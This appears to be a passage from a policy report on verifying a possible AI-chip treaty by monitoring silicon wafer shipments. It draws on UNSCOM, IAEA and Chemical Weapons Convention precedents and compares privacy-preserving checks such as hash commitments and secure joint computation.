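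The companies still held back some of the information. TSMC said that its reply disclosed no customer-specific data. According to South Korean press reports at the time, Samsung and SK hynix also left out their customers' names and gave some figures only by broad category. Taiwan's economy ministry later avoided the subject of customer data and stressed that Taiwanese chipmakers valued cooperation with "like-minded partners".

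More than 150 respondents, including nearly every major chipmaker, answered the U.S. Department of Commerce's request for information, according to *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). The median stock of the chips that buyers found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021. Median demand had risen by as much as 17 percent. The department also learned which kinds of chips were scarcest, such as microcontrollers made with older processes. The main bottleneck was "wafer production capacity", meaning the fabs' capacity to process wafers rather than the supply of blank ones.

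All these findings are medians or statements about groups of companies, so calculating them doesn't require customers' names. Raimondo said the survey had produced no evidence of hoarding, but it was poorly suited to finding a hoarder because the largest chipmaker withheld customer details. An inspectorate that received the same kind of answers could describe the wafer market well and still miss a hidden fab.

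It is unclear whether any wafer maker replied. The U.S. Department of Commerce sorted respondents by their role in the supply chain when it published the results, but did not name them. According to its press release, respondents also complained of a lack of raw materials, but that complaint could have come from a chipmaker as easily as from a wafer maker. Any wafer maker's reply would be in the public docket, BIS-2021-0036, with confidential parts removed and the company's name left out if it chose to stay anonymous.

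Raimondo admitted in January 2022 that "in a few instances" the department had not got what it needed, but she declined to name the companies. She planned to approach them one by one and repeated that she could use legal powers to make them answer. Shepardson noted that the United States could compel foreign chip companies with American operations to reply. There seems to be no public account of what the follow-up produced.

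Much of this would also apply to wafers, because the same companies would be involved. TSMC and Samsung, which declined to name their own customers, are among the largest customers in the wafer makers' files and would probably object to being named there. The department asked for each product's top three customers, but a hidden fab would be far too small to appear on that list, so an inspectorate would have to ask about the smallest and newest buyers instead. Companies might accept this more readily, since the largest customers' volumes are the most valuable secret in the files.

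### Growth media in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq denied ever having an offensive biological weapons programme. The evidence that disproved this concerned growth media, the nutrient mixtures laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but a weapons plant can use the same mixtures to grow anthrax in large tanks.

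In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance, comparing the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired with what it could account for. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the review strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that the Al Hakam factory made biological weapons. In December they wrote to a handful of governments asking about sales of biological materials to Iraq. JTA, a news agency, cited intelligence experts who said that Israel had supplied copies of papers on the sale of 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s by Oxoid, a British company. According to the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM also discovered that the importer was a division of Iraq's Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization.

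The quantities were far beyond any medical need. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that the whereabouts of 17 tonnes were in question. That amount would have supplied the hospitals for about 85 years. The packaging was also suspicious, because hospital laboratories buy growth media in small packets and much of this had come in large drums. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that the documents Iraq offered to explain the purchases were forged.

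In March 1995, at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions on Iraq, but the evidence about growth media persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major programme. Iraq admitted to the offensive programme in July. In August, Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country, and the inspectors then obtained a large collection of documents. Much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations (United Nations, 1995). The sales records had shown that Iraq was lying, but inspectors needed other sources to learn what it had made.

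None of these accounts suggests that Oxoid volunteered its records. Its home government was also discreet. In April 1995, a member of the British parliament asked which Western companies had supplied Iraq with materials for biological weapons. The minister, David Davis, replied that the government did not usually comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies trading with Iraq (Hansard, 1995). This discretion protects a supplier's reputation and may make other companies more willing to help, but it also protects the reputation of a supplier that refuses.

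In January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several other governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases. It could not produce a material balance for biological weapons, which would compare what Iraq had acquired with what it had used or destroyed, because it had "no firm basis for either side", according to the United Nations (1999). UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, later obtained some more information from suppliers, but inspectors never verified what had happened to about 2,160 kilograms of growth media.

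The case is encouraging for wafer monitoring in one respect. Growth media, like wafers, are an ordinary product with mostly lawful uses, but inspectors only had to show that Iraq had bought far more than any lawful use could explain, without proving that a particular drum had gone to a weapons plant. A country without a chip industry that bought 30,000 prime 300 mm wafers would be in the same position.

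Purchase records would not expose a country with large fabs as they exposed Iraq. Iraq's 1988 imports of bacterial growth media were almost 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. The wafers for 100,000 AI processors would add only 0.26 percent to one large fab's yearly purchases, an increase its managers could explain without forging anything. UNSCOM recognised a related limit when it planned its long-term monitoring of Iraq, and argued in April 1995 that import monitoring should concentrate on items Iraq would have to import to restart a banned programme (United Nations, 1995). By that reasoning, wafer records are most useful against states that cannot make their own wafers.

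UNSCOM also learned of the purchases late, about six years after Iraq bought most of the growth media in 1988. A hidden fab, by contrast, could turn its first wafers into chips in about three months. Old records would still help inspectors reconstruct what a state had made, but only if the wafer makers had kept them. A wafer law should therefore require companies to keep shipping records for at least ten years.

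In March 1996 the Security Council set up a more systematic arrangement. Resolution 1051 required both Iraq and the governments of exporting countries to notify the UN of sales of listed dual-use items to Iraq, so that inspectors could compare the two sets of notifications. The Council could impose this because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. Negotiators of a chip treaty would have to persuade the United States, China and their chipmakers to accept such a system.

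### What suppliers tell nuclear inspectors

The IAEA became more interested in suppliers after December 2003, when the world learned of Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme. Libya had bought through an international network of traders, and inspectors visiting declared nuclear sites had little chance of seeing that network. The agency created a unit to analyse nuclear trade in November 2004. The unit's head described its work in *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), an article in the agency's bulletin.

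In 2006 the IAEA started a programme to collect information from governments and companies on suspicious purchases. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 governments, and several were sharing records of export denials, in which a government refuses to license a sale, and unfulfilled enquiries, in which someone asks a company for a sensitive item and the company does not supply it. The programme is based on the assumption that a state with a secret nuclear project must buy some items on the open market and will leave traces when it tries.

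Companies can report unfulfilled enquiries more easily than customer lists. They have no supply contract with the enquirer, so they usually owe it less secrecy and lose no sales by reporting it. If an unknown company asked a wafer maker for several hundred prime 300 mm wafers a month, refused to identify the fab, and wanted delivery to a freight warehouse, the wafer maker could decline and report the enquiry to its government without revealing anything about customers such as TSMC or Samsung.

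Tarvainen mentioned several reasons for companies to watch their sales. Some want to avoid helping anyone build nuclear weapons. Companies that break export controls also risk being blacklisted, losing their export rights and paying penalties of up to a hundred million dollars. These motives are weaker for wafer makers, because few of their sales need an export licence and selling to a new chip company is not shameful. A treaty could strengthen them by making it illegal to deliver wafers to undeclared fabs.

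The results of the programme are hard to judge because the IAEA promised the participating governments a high degree of confidentiality, and Tarvainen did not name any covert project that an enquiry had exposed. To get more information, IAEA staff proposed that the agency's board ask all member states for export data, enquiries and denials, still on a voluntary basis, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 exporting countries as members, shared export denials among its members but did not regularly send them to the IAEA.

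Some of the reporting is compulsory for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than its older inspection agreements do. Under the 1997 model text, a government reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials every quarter, including the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. The importing government must confirm the details if the IAEA asks.

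A similar rule for wafers would reveal deliveries to unlisted addresses without requiring a company to disclose its prices or whole customer list. But protocol reports come from governments, and Tarvainen warned that a state may be unaware of deals in its free-trade zones, where controls can be minimal, and that a state with a secret programme will not declare its own part in it.

IAEA analysts therefore check the reports against other sources. In *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, Mead follows an analyst who compares declarations with public trade records, including the UN's Comtrade database. She checks the quantities, dates and places of deals, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. If something does not match, the IAEA can ask the government about it or send inspectors.

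Public trade records would be less helpful for wafers because the international customs code for doped silicon wafers, 3818, does not separate 300 mm wafers from smaller ones or from wafers for solar panels. Governments could agree on a separate code for prime 300 mm wafers and then use customs data to check the wafer makers' reports at little expense. Customs data would still not cover domestic sales, such as SUMCO's to fabs in Japan.

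Wafers also have more honest buyers than uranium centrifuge parts do. Few organisations have a lawful use for centrifuge parts, so almost any unexpected enquiry deserves attention. Wafer makers hear from traders, laboratories and small chip companies, and they turn many of them away in a shortage. In August 2026, when GlobalWafers' factories were nearly full, an enquiry that didn't lead to a sale would often have meant only that the company had no wafers to spare. Wafer makers would need a narrower rule, perhaps to report enquiries only when the buyer would not identify a declared fab or registered laboratory.

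### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for routine reporting because it covers chemicals that industry trades in large quantities for lawful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, carries out its inspections. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses outside weapons, while companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk for ordinary products such as plastics and pesticides.

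Companies report to their own national authority, which passes declarations to the OPCW. In Britain, a company must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it makes, processes or uses more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne of it in a year, depending on the chemical, according to UK government guidance (2025). The OPCW can inspect a site once it exceeds ten times that amount. Britain's declarations draw on reports from companies, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* apply to every company and individual under US jurisdiction.

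The trade data that the OPCW receives do not name customers. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, each government adds up its companies' imports and exports and declares one yearly total for each chemical and each partner country. These totals show, for example, how much of a chemical Germany sold to Brazil, but not which companies sold or bought it. A plant that sells a Schedule 2 chemical at home needs to state only whether it went to another manufacturer, a trader or some other destination.

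#### How often the figures disagree

The exporting and importing governments declare the same trade separately, so the OPCW can compare their figures. It records a discrepancy when the figures differ by more than the convention's threshold for that chemical. The declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states (OPCW, 2025). Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those (70 percent) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 states.

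The figures had hardly improved in four years. For 2019, 581 of 817 transfers above the threshold (71 percent) showed discrepancies, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). Over that time the OPCW had written to governments about their mismatches and held workshops for officials.

Most known causes of discrepancies are innocent. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing mistakes and confusion between litres and kilograms or between kilograms and tonnes. Some countries use a comma as a decimal point and others use it to separate thousands, so "1,500 tonnes" can be read as either 1.5 tonnes or 1,500 tonnes. In another example, two countries require companies to report only shipments of at least a tonne. The exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes because its other sellers each fell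 below the limit, while the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes. When governments check their records and find no error, they can tell the OPCW that the cause is "not identified", and the mismatch remains.

Wafers would avoid some of these problems but not others:

| Cause of disagreement for chemicals | Would it affect wafers? |
|---|---|
| Wrong units | Less often, since companies count wafers, but some figures are in boxes or square inches |
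| Mixtures that contain a listed chemical | No |
| One chemical declared as another | Sometimes, if one side calls a wafer prime and the other calls it a test wafer |
| Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January | Yes, if governments report yearly totals |
| Different national thresholds | Only if governments may set their own |
| Transit countries and free ports | Yes, and billing through a parent company would add to the confusion |

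The OPCW's figures suggest that reporting each shipment separately could reduce discrepancies. Governments must notify the OPCW of each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical separately. For 2023 they declared 29 such transfers, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. The comparison with the 567 discrepancies is not quite fair, because with so few transfers each one can receive careful attention. But reporting individual shipments also removes the end-of-year problem and lets officials match one document with another instead of comparing two national totals.

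Wafer makers could also report individual shipments, despite the large volumes. The world produces the equivalent of about ten million 300 mm wafers a month. If the average shipment held 2,000 wafers, companies would send about 5,000 electronic notices a month, and they already produce shipping papers for each shipment. The receiving fab would confirm the quantity, and the inspectorate would need to examine only unconfirmed shipments and those sent to unlisted addresses.

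Yearly totals would produce far more work. Suppose wafer makers reported 1,000 totals a year, one for each pair of supplier plant and customer site. At the chemical rate, about 700 would disagree with the customers' figures. Even if better counting cut the rate to 5 percent, 50 would disagree, slightly more than the 45 unexplained events a year in the earlier example of false alerts.

A diversion could go unreported if it stayed below the declaration thresholds. The table applies the convention's thresholds to wafers, assuming each wafer weighs about 128 grams and yields about 31 working AI processors.

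| Class of chemical | Yearly threshold | Equivalent in 300 mm wafers | Processors they could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the most toxic | 1 kg | 8 | 250 |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 780 | 25,000 |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 7,800 | 250,000 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 235,000 | 7.4 million |

If lawmakers set the declaration threshold for wafers as they would for a bulk chemical, a state could make millions of processors from wafers traded without being declared. A useful threshold would be a few hundred wafers at most.

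#### How the OPCW protects secrets

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to ask only for the minimum of information it needs, and requires it to treat information as confidential if the government that supplied it says so. The organisation's guidance for national authorities, OPCW (2008), confirms that each government makes the final decision on how secret its information is. Where possible, staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Very sensitive documents can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them.

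OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. Governments receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on their territory. If someone leaks information, the director-general investigates and can punish the person, and in serious cases can also lift their legal immunity. In routine emails to the OPCW about trade discrepancies, governments should use a code for the case and leave out the other country's name.

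Two of the rules would worry wafer makers. First, the OPCW is not liable when its staff leak confidential information, so a company that lost a customer because of a leak could not claim compensation from the OPCW. Second, the OPCW routinely gives member states the data they need to be confident that others are complying, including annual declarations. If a chip treaty had the same rule, China would receive data on TSMC's wafer purchases and the United States would receive data on Chinese fabs' purchases.

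National totals also protect chemical companies better than they would protect wafer makers. Hundreds of companies may contribute to a country's chemical exports, but nearly all of Germany's 300 mm wafers come from Siltronic, and Ireland has only one company with a large 300 mm fab, Intel. A declaration of German wafer exports to Ireland would therefore come close to revealing Siltronic's sales to Intel, even with both names removed. The small number of companies makes the wafer industry practical to monitor but also makes its figures hard to anonymize. An inspectorate would need stricter limits on who could see the figures, or a technical way to check them without seeing them.

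#### What the declarations miss

Many governments in the Chemical Weapons Convention report late or have incomplete laws. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities met the deadline, according to the OPCW. By the end of that year, 164 of the 193 members had reported passing laws to carry out the convention, and 128 of those had laws covering all the basic measures. A wafer treaty would involve far fewer governments, and the main ones have experienced export-control offices, so late reports and incomplete laws should be less common.

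Inspections correct some of the errors. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, at about 4 percent of the 5,072 sites open to inspection. It found no sign of serious non-compliance, but in 108 cases the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Because of errors in the declarations, inspectors visited three other sites that they had no right to inspect. If companies that want to comply make this many mistakes, a wafer inspectorate would have to expect honest fabs to make mistakes too.

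The declarations are much weaker against a government that lies. Syria amended its first declaration 20 times as OPCW experts questioned it, and the amendments added a production facility, four research facilities and work on six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, the experts still had 19 unresolved issues with Syria. A state hiding a fab would likewise control the national authority that collected its declarations. Reports from wafer makers in other countries would help because that state could not edit them, but reports from its own wafer makers would need outside checks.

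### What made suppliers cooperate

Suppliers reported most regularly when the law required it. Chemical companies report every year because national law requires it of them and their domestic competitors. They also disclose less than a wafer maker would, since the OPCW's trade figures do not identify their customers. So although chemical companies have accepted this system for three decades, that is only moderate evidence that wafer makers would accept a duty to name buyers and delivery sites.

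Pressure from the United States produced quick but incomplete results. Washington could threaten chipmakers in 2021 because they had American operations or depended on American customers. At least four of the five large wafer makers have American plants, so the same threat would matter to them. But Raimondo's experience suggests that companies will answer general questions to avoid a confrontation and withhold the names their customers care about most. A survey like hers could help an inspectorate estimate normal demand before a treaty began, but it would be a poor way to look for violations.

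Home governments sometimes helped and sometimes hindered cooperation. The South Korean government spoke up for its companies in 2021, and the British government protected suppliers' identities in 1995. Israel gave UNSCOM papers about another country's company, which did no harm to Israeli businesses. This suggests that some of the best information about wafers might come from governments with no wafer industry to protect. For example, a country whose port handled a suspicious shipment could give an inspectorate the freight papers even if the wafer maker and its home government provided nothing.

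Suppliers worry most about their reputation when the buyer is already under suspicion. After 1991, no company wanted to be named in the newspapers as a supplier to Iraq's weapons programmes, and nuclear suppliers have similar reasons to avoid covert buyers. A wafer maker has little to fear from selling to a fab that no one suspects. It would have more reason to be careful if the inspectorate published a list of declared fabs, because a company that shipped to any other address could no longer claim not to know that the buyer was undeclared.

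## Could inspectors check volumes without seeing customer lists?

Inspectors could confirm, without learning who bought from whom, that the number of wafers suppliers sold matches the number fabs received. They could also confirm that every recorded delivery went to a declared address. But these checks rely on the figures companies enter, so they miss false entries and wafer makers outside the scheme.

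A small example helps to compare the possible designs. In one quarter, three suppliers sell wafers to two declared fabs, and the fabs declare what they received:

| | Fab X | Fab Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by supplier A | 25,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Sold by supplier B | 20,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Sold by supplier C | 15,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| All sales | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
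| Receipts the fab declares | 60,000 | 38,000 | 98,000 |

The missing 2,000 wafers could yield about 62,000 AI processors. Inspectors want to know what happened to those wafers, and the companies want to keep the rest of the table secret.

### National authorities that report only totals

In the simplest design, each company reports to its own government, which adds up the figures and sends the inspectorate a total. If the totals showed sales of 100,000 wafers and receipts of 98,000, the inspectorate would have to ask the governments to find the source of the difference.

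Chemical inspectors already work this way, but the process is slow. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments declare each year's chemical trade early in the following year and hear about mismatches that summer. Resolving a mismatch can take from several months to more than a year. If a hidden fab received its first wafers in January 2028, it could have chips by April, but on this schedule inspectors would not learn of a mismatch until the summer of 2029.

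*MATCH 2.0* tested a shared ledger in which buyer and seller each enter a shipment, and the software flags any difference before governments add up their totals. Companies can add corrections but cannot erase the original entry. Twelve national authorities and the chemical weapons inspectorate tried the system with invented countries and companies. Some authorities worried about "verification creep", in which officials would gradually gain access to individual transactions that the treaty lets companies keep private. Others thought seeing individual transfers would be useful.

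One critic complained that the ledger was "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". Vestergaard and colleagues acknowledged that it is not meant to detect deliberate smuggling, but argued that fewer honest errors would make suspicious shipments easier to see. A wafer ledger would have the same limitation, because a supplier colluding with a hidden fab would leave those shipments out.

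Totals would be much more useful if each authority reported one for deliveries to addresses on the inspectorate's list and another for all other deliveries. The second total should be close to zero once laboratories and warehouses have registered. Inspectors could then notice a new hidden fab buying 265 wafers a month, which they would miss in a national total of 100,000.

### An auditor who sees everything

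The companies could instead give their full records to an independent auditor, who would compare them and report only anomalies. In the example, the auditor would see at once that supplier C recorded 10,000 wafers for fab Y, but fab Y recorded only 8,000 from C. The auditor could ask both for their shipping papers and tell the inspectorate only if they could not satisfactorily explain the difference.

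Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, used an accountant in a similar way. Twenty companies sent their questionnaires for the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) directly to the accounting firm Alexander Grant, which published only combined figures. This hid each company's output from its competitors, much as SEMI's pooled wafer statistics do.

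The accountants did not try to verify the answers. They also had to estimate production in countries that did not report. They assumed that Soviet production grew by 18 percent a year, the rate in the country's published figures for 1968 to 1975, and that China produced nothing. These estimates made up more than a fifth of world production of FC-12 in 1981. Such estimates were good enough for studying the atmosphere, but a treaty inspectorate could not assume that a country's unreported wafer production was zero.

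A wafer auditor would therefore need the right to check shipping papers and visit addresses. The auditor could also look for patterns that nobody had specified in advance, such as several small buyers sharing one warehouse. But one office would then hold every large chipmaker's purchasing data, and a single hacker or dishonest employee could expose all of it. The United States and China would also have to agree on an auditor.

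### Reading the files at the supplier's office

Inspectors could avoid creating a central database by reading records that name customers on the supplier's premises, as chemical inspectors can do with very sensitive documents. They would take away only agreed notes, such as "all deliveries went to listed addresses". Scher and Thiergart stressed that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not yet ready. Wafer records seem to suit this approach because they are ordinary business files held by a few companies.

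An inspector at supplier C's office would find 10,000 wafers recorded for fab Y but could not tell that fab Y had declared only 8,000 from that supplier. Someone would have to bring fab Y's figures there or take supplier C's away to compare the two. The same problem arises when a fab changes supplier, because each wafer maker has only half the evidence. The inspectors would also see every customer's name.

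The supplier could also alter its files before the inspectors arrived. A cryptographic commitment would make that much harder.

### Fixing the records in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix its records now, keep them secret, and reveal chosen entries later. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a scheme for nuclear negotiations with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, but North Korea feared that the list would help an attacker choose targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it site by site as negotiations advanced.

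The scheme uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the text, or find a second text that gives the same code. A wafer maker with four entries would proceed as follows:

1. It writes each entry separately, with the buyer, address, date and quantity, and adds a long random number.
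2. It calculates a code for each entry: h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
3. It joins the codes in pairs and calculates a new code for each pair, then does the same with the two results. This structure is known as a Merkle tree.
4. It publishes only the final code:

top code = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Here H is the hash function. To open the third entry, the company gives inspectors its text and random number, along with h₄ and the combined code H(h₁, h₂). The inspectors calculate h₃ themselves, combine it with the codes they received, and check that the result equals the published top code. If it does, the company has not changed the entry since publication. The inspectors learn nothing about the content of the other three entries.

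The random number is essential because wafer quantities are easy to guess. Without it, an inspector who knew the buyer, address and date could calculate the code for every quantity up to 100,000 in less than a second and see which one matched. The company also includes a second random number, supplied by the inspectorate, to prove that it made the commitment after receiving that number. If each month's signed commitment also includes a code for the previous month's commitment, the company cannot later substitute different records for earlier months.

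Philippe and colleagues gave every square on a map of North Korea its own entry, including squares with no site. With squares about a mile across, this took 151,200 entries. An empty entry's code looks like any other, so the codes do not reveal where the sites are. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, North Korea could open the entry for that square and prove whether the original declaration had included it.

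The same method would work well for wafer deliveries. A world map at that resolution has about 233 million squares, and opening one would take only 29 codes, less than a kilobyte of data. Inspectors who had spotted a suspicious building on satellite images could ask every wafer maker to open the entry for its square. If all the entries were empty and the building later turned out to contain wafers marked with one supplier's code, that supplier would have to explain a record it could no longer change. The companies would learn from each request which location inspectors suspected, so inspectors would be wise to ask about many other squares at the same time.

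Inspectors could also open entries at random. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed letting a public random number generator choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. Suppose a wafer maker disguised twelve monthly deliveries to a hidden fab as sales to a declared one. If inspectors opened a tenth of all entries and checked them with the named buyers, the chance of finding at least one false entry would be

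1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If they opened only 2 percent of entries, the chance would fall to about 22 percent. Opening more entries would catch more false ones but reveal more customers. The check also fails if the declared fab knowingly confirms false deliveries.

A newer tool could avoid most of this disclosure. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Its system proves that committed warhead records comply with a treaty's limits. A wafer maker could similarly prove that every delivery in its committed records went to a listed address. Inspectors would then know that the records contained no new, unlisted buyer, without seeing the names of existing buyers.

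A weakness in the hash function could let a company replace old records or let inspectors read secret ones. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggested combining two hash functions, with each side choosing one it trusts, so that the system stays secure as long as either function does. The warhead system combines American and Russian standards, and a chip treaty could combine an American one with a Chinese one.

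### Comparing figures through joint computation

Secure joint computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secret figures without revealing them to anyone. Each company splits its number into random pieces and sends them to servers under separate control. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 11* explains that the company picks all but one of the pieces at random, then chooses the last so that the pieces together give the true number.

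Suppose the inspectorate, an industry association and a neutral government each run a server. To hide the size of the original numbers, everyone keeps only the last six digits of any sum. Supplier A's pieces, for example, add up to 2,040,000, which becomes 40,000.

| | Secret figure | Inspectorate's server | Association's server | Neutral server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 40,000 | 712,305 | 548,917 | 778,778 |
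| Supplier B | 35,000 | 203,664 | 91,450 | 739,886 |
| Supplier C | 25,000 | 866,021 | 430,278 | 728,701 |
| Fab X | 60,000 | 155,930 | 617,204 | 286,866 |
| Fab Y | 38,000 | 941,276 | 302,518 | 794,206 |
| Suppliers minus fabs | | 684,784 | 150,923 | 166,293 |

Each server adds up the suppliers' pieces in its own column, subtracts the fabs' pieces and publishes the result. The three results add up to 1,002,000, so the difference is 2,000. Even two servers that shared their data could not work out any company's figure, because the third piece could be any number.

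All parties learn only that sales exceed receipts by 2,000 wafers. Supplier A does not learn how much its competitors sold, and the inspectorate does not learn any company's volume. The servers could reveal even less by running a further calculation that shows only whether the gap is larger than an agreed tolerance. This would satisfy most of the competition-law concern about suppliers seeing one another's sales.

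To find the missing wafers, the servers repeat the comparison for each of the six pairs of supplier and fab. Five pairs give zero, and the sixth, supplier C and fab Y, gives 2,000. Pairs that don't trade also give zero, so the zeros do not reveal who buys from whom. Inspectors then ask only supplier C and fab Y to open their committed records for the quarter. The records may show that the wafers left supplier C on the last day of the quarter and reached fab Y the next week. If the records show that the wafers arrived but fab Y cannot present them, inspectors have a reason to search the fab.

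The closest working example comes from tax collection. Estonia was losing more than 220 million euros a year to value-added tax fraud, partly because companies did not declare their sales. In 2013 its president blocked a law requiring companies to report their invoices, objecting to a database of "almost all of Estonia's business secrets". *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues) describes a prototype that compared sellers' and buyers' figures in encrypted form. The tax board would see only risk scores and could then request the detailed records of suspicious companies.

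The planned hosts were the tax board, a traders' association and a government registry office. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that the prototype could process a month of Estonian invoices, about 50 million transactions, in ten days on hardware costing 20,000 euros. Wafer makers would send only about 5,000 shipments a month, so computing power should not be an obstacle.

The tax board accepted that the method gave better privacy but built an ordinary, unencrypted system after the president allowed a revised law to pass. Its analysts also disliked having to share their fraud-detection rules with the other hosts. Wafer inspectors would have the same problem, because a state that learned the tolerance was 2,000 wafers could divert 1,900.

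Governments have also tried joint computation on trade statistics. A United Nations pilot announced in 2022 used it to compare pairs of countries' import and export figures, according to the British government page *National Statistics, Education and Transport*. The American, British, Dutch and Italian statistical offices took part, and the pilot used public trade data, according to University College Dublin's *UN Launches First of its Kind ‘Privacy Lab’ to Unlock Benefits*. The pilot therefore tested the software but did not show whether governments would trust it with secrets.

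One computer that every side has inspected could replace the separate servers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposed a mutually verified data centre for private computations about AI systems, possibly in a neutral location. Wafer records would need only a small machine, but each side would still have to make sure that the others had not tampered with it.

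### What each design needs to see

A match between total sales and total receipts does not reveal a supplier change. If fab X moved 10,000 wafers of its orders from supplier A to supplier B, sales would still be 100,000. To catch changes like this, or a new account, each design needs more specific data:

| Design | To catch a new account | To catch a supplier change |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | A separate total for unlisted addresses | Each fab's purchases by supplier, which are no longer mere totals |
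| Independent auditor | Buyer and address for every shipment | Several quarters of shipments from every supplier |
| Files on the premises | The supplier's customer list and shipping papers | Notes from visits to both suppliers, or the fab's own purchase records |
| Commitments | An entry for each address, and proof that all are listed | Entries for the same fab from both suppliers over time |
| Joint computation | Address codes to compare with the list of declared sites | Secret figures for each supplier and fab in successive periods |

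New accounts matter more than supplier changes, which would produce many false alarms and few discoveries. To monitor new accounts, a monthly commitment and occasional visits to the supplier's office would probably be enough. These would also be easier to explain to a parliament than joint computation, which is most useful if governments want to compare many companies' figures but cannot agree on an auditor.

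### What privacy methods cannot fix

Cryptography can hide the entries but can't show whether they are true. If supplier C and fab Y both enter 8,000 wafers instead of the actual 10,000, their figures match. Fab Y can also cheat without its supplier's help by declaring all 10,000 wafers, passing 2,000 to a hidden production line and recording them as scrap. The difference between the two figures is then still zero. Only checks on physical evidence, such as stock, scrap and shipping papers, can expose these lies.

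If a supplier takes no part, inspectors have no figures from it to compare. EIA (2023), an environmental campaign group, pointed to unexpected emissions of CFC-11 after the gas was phased out worldwide. Investigators attributed them to illegal production and use. The gas could be measured in the air even though no producer had reported it. A secretly made wafer leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to rely on sources such as whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends for finding undeclared computing.

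Finally, a result can reveal confidential data even if the calculation does not. If the servers published supplier A's total of 40,000, fab X could subtract its own 25,000 and learn that fab Y had bought 15,000. If supplier A had only one customer, the total would be that customer's order. Statistical offices often withhold totals that cover fewer than three companies, but in the wafer industry that rule would block many of the most useful figures.

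Adding random noise to the results, as the United Nations pilot did, would not help much. To hide whether fab X had bought 60,000 wafers or none, the noise would have to be tens of thousands of wafers, which would also hide the missing 2,000. It is safer to publish no totals and tell inspectors only the size of the gap between sales and receipts, or only whether there is one.
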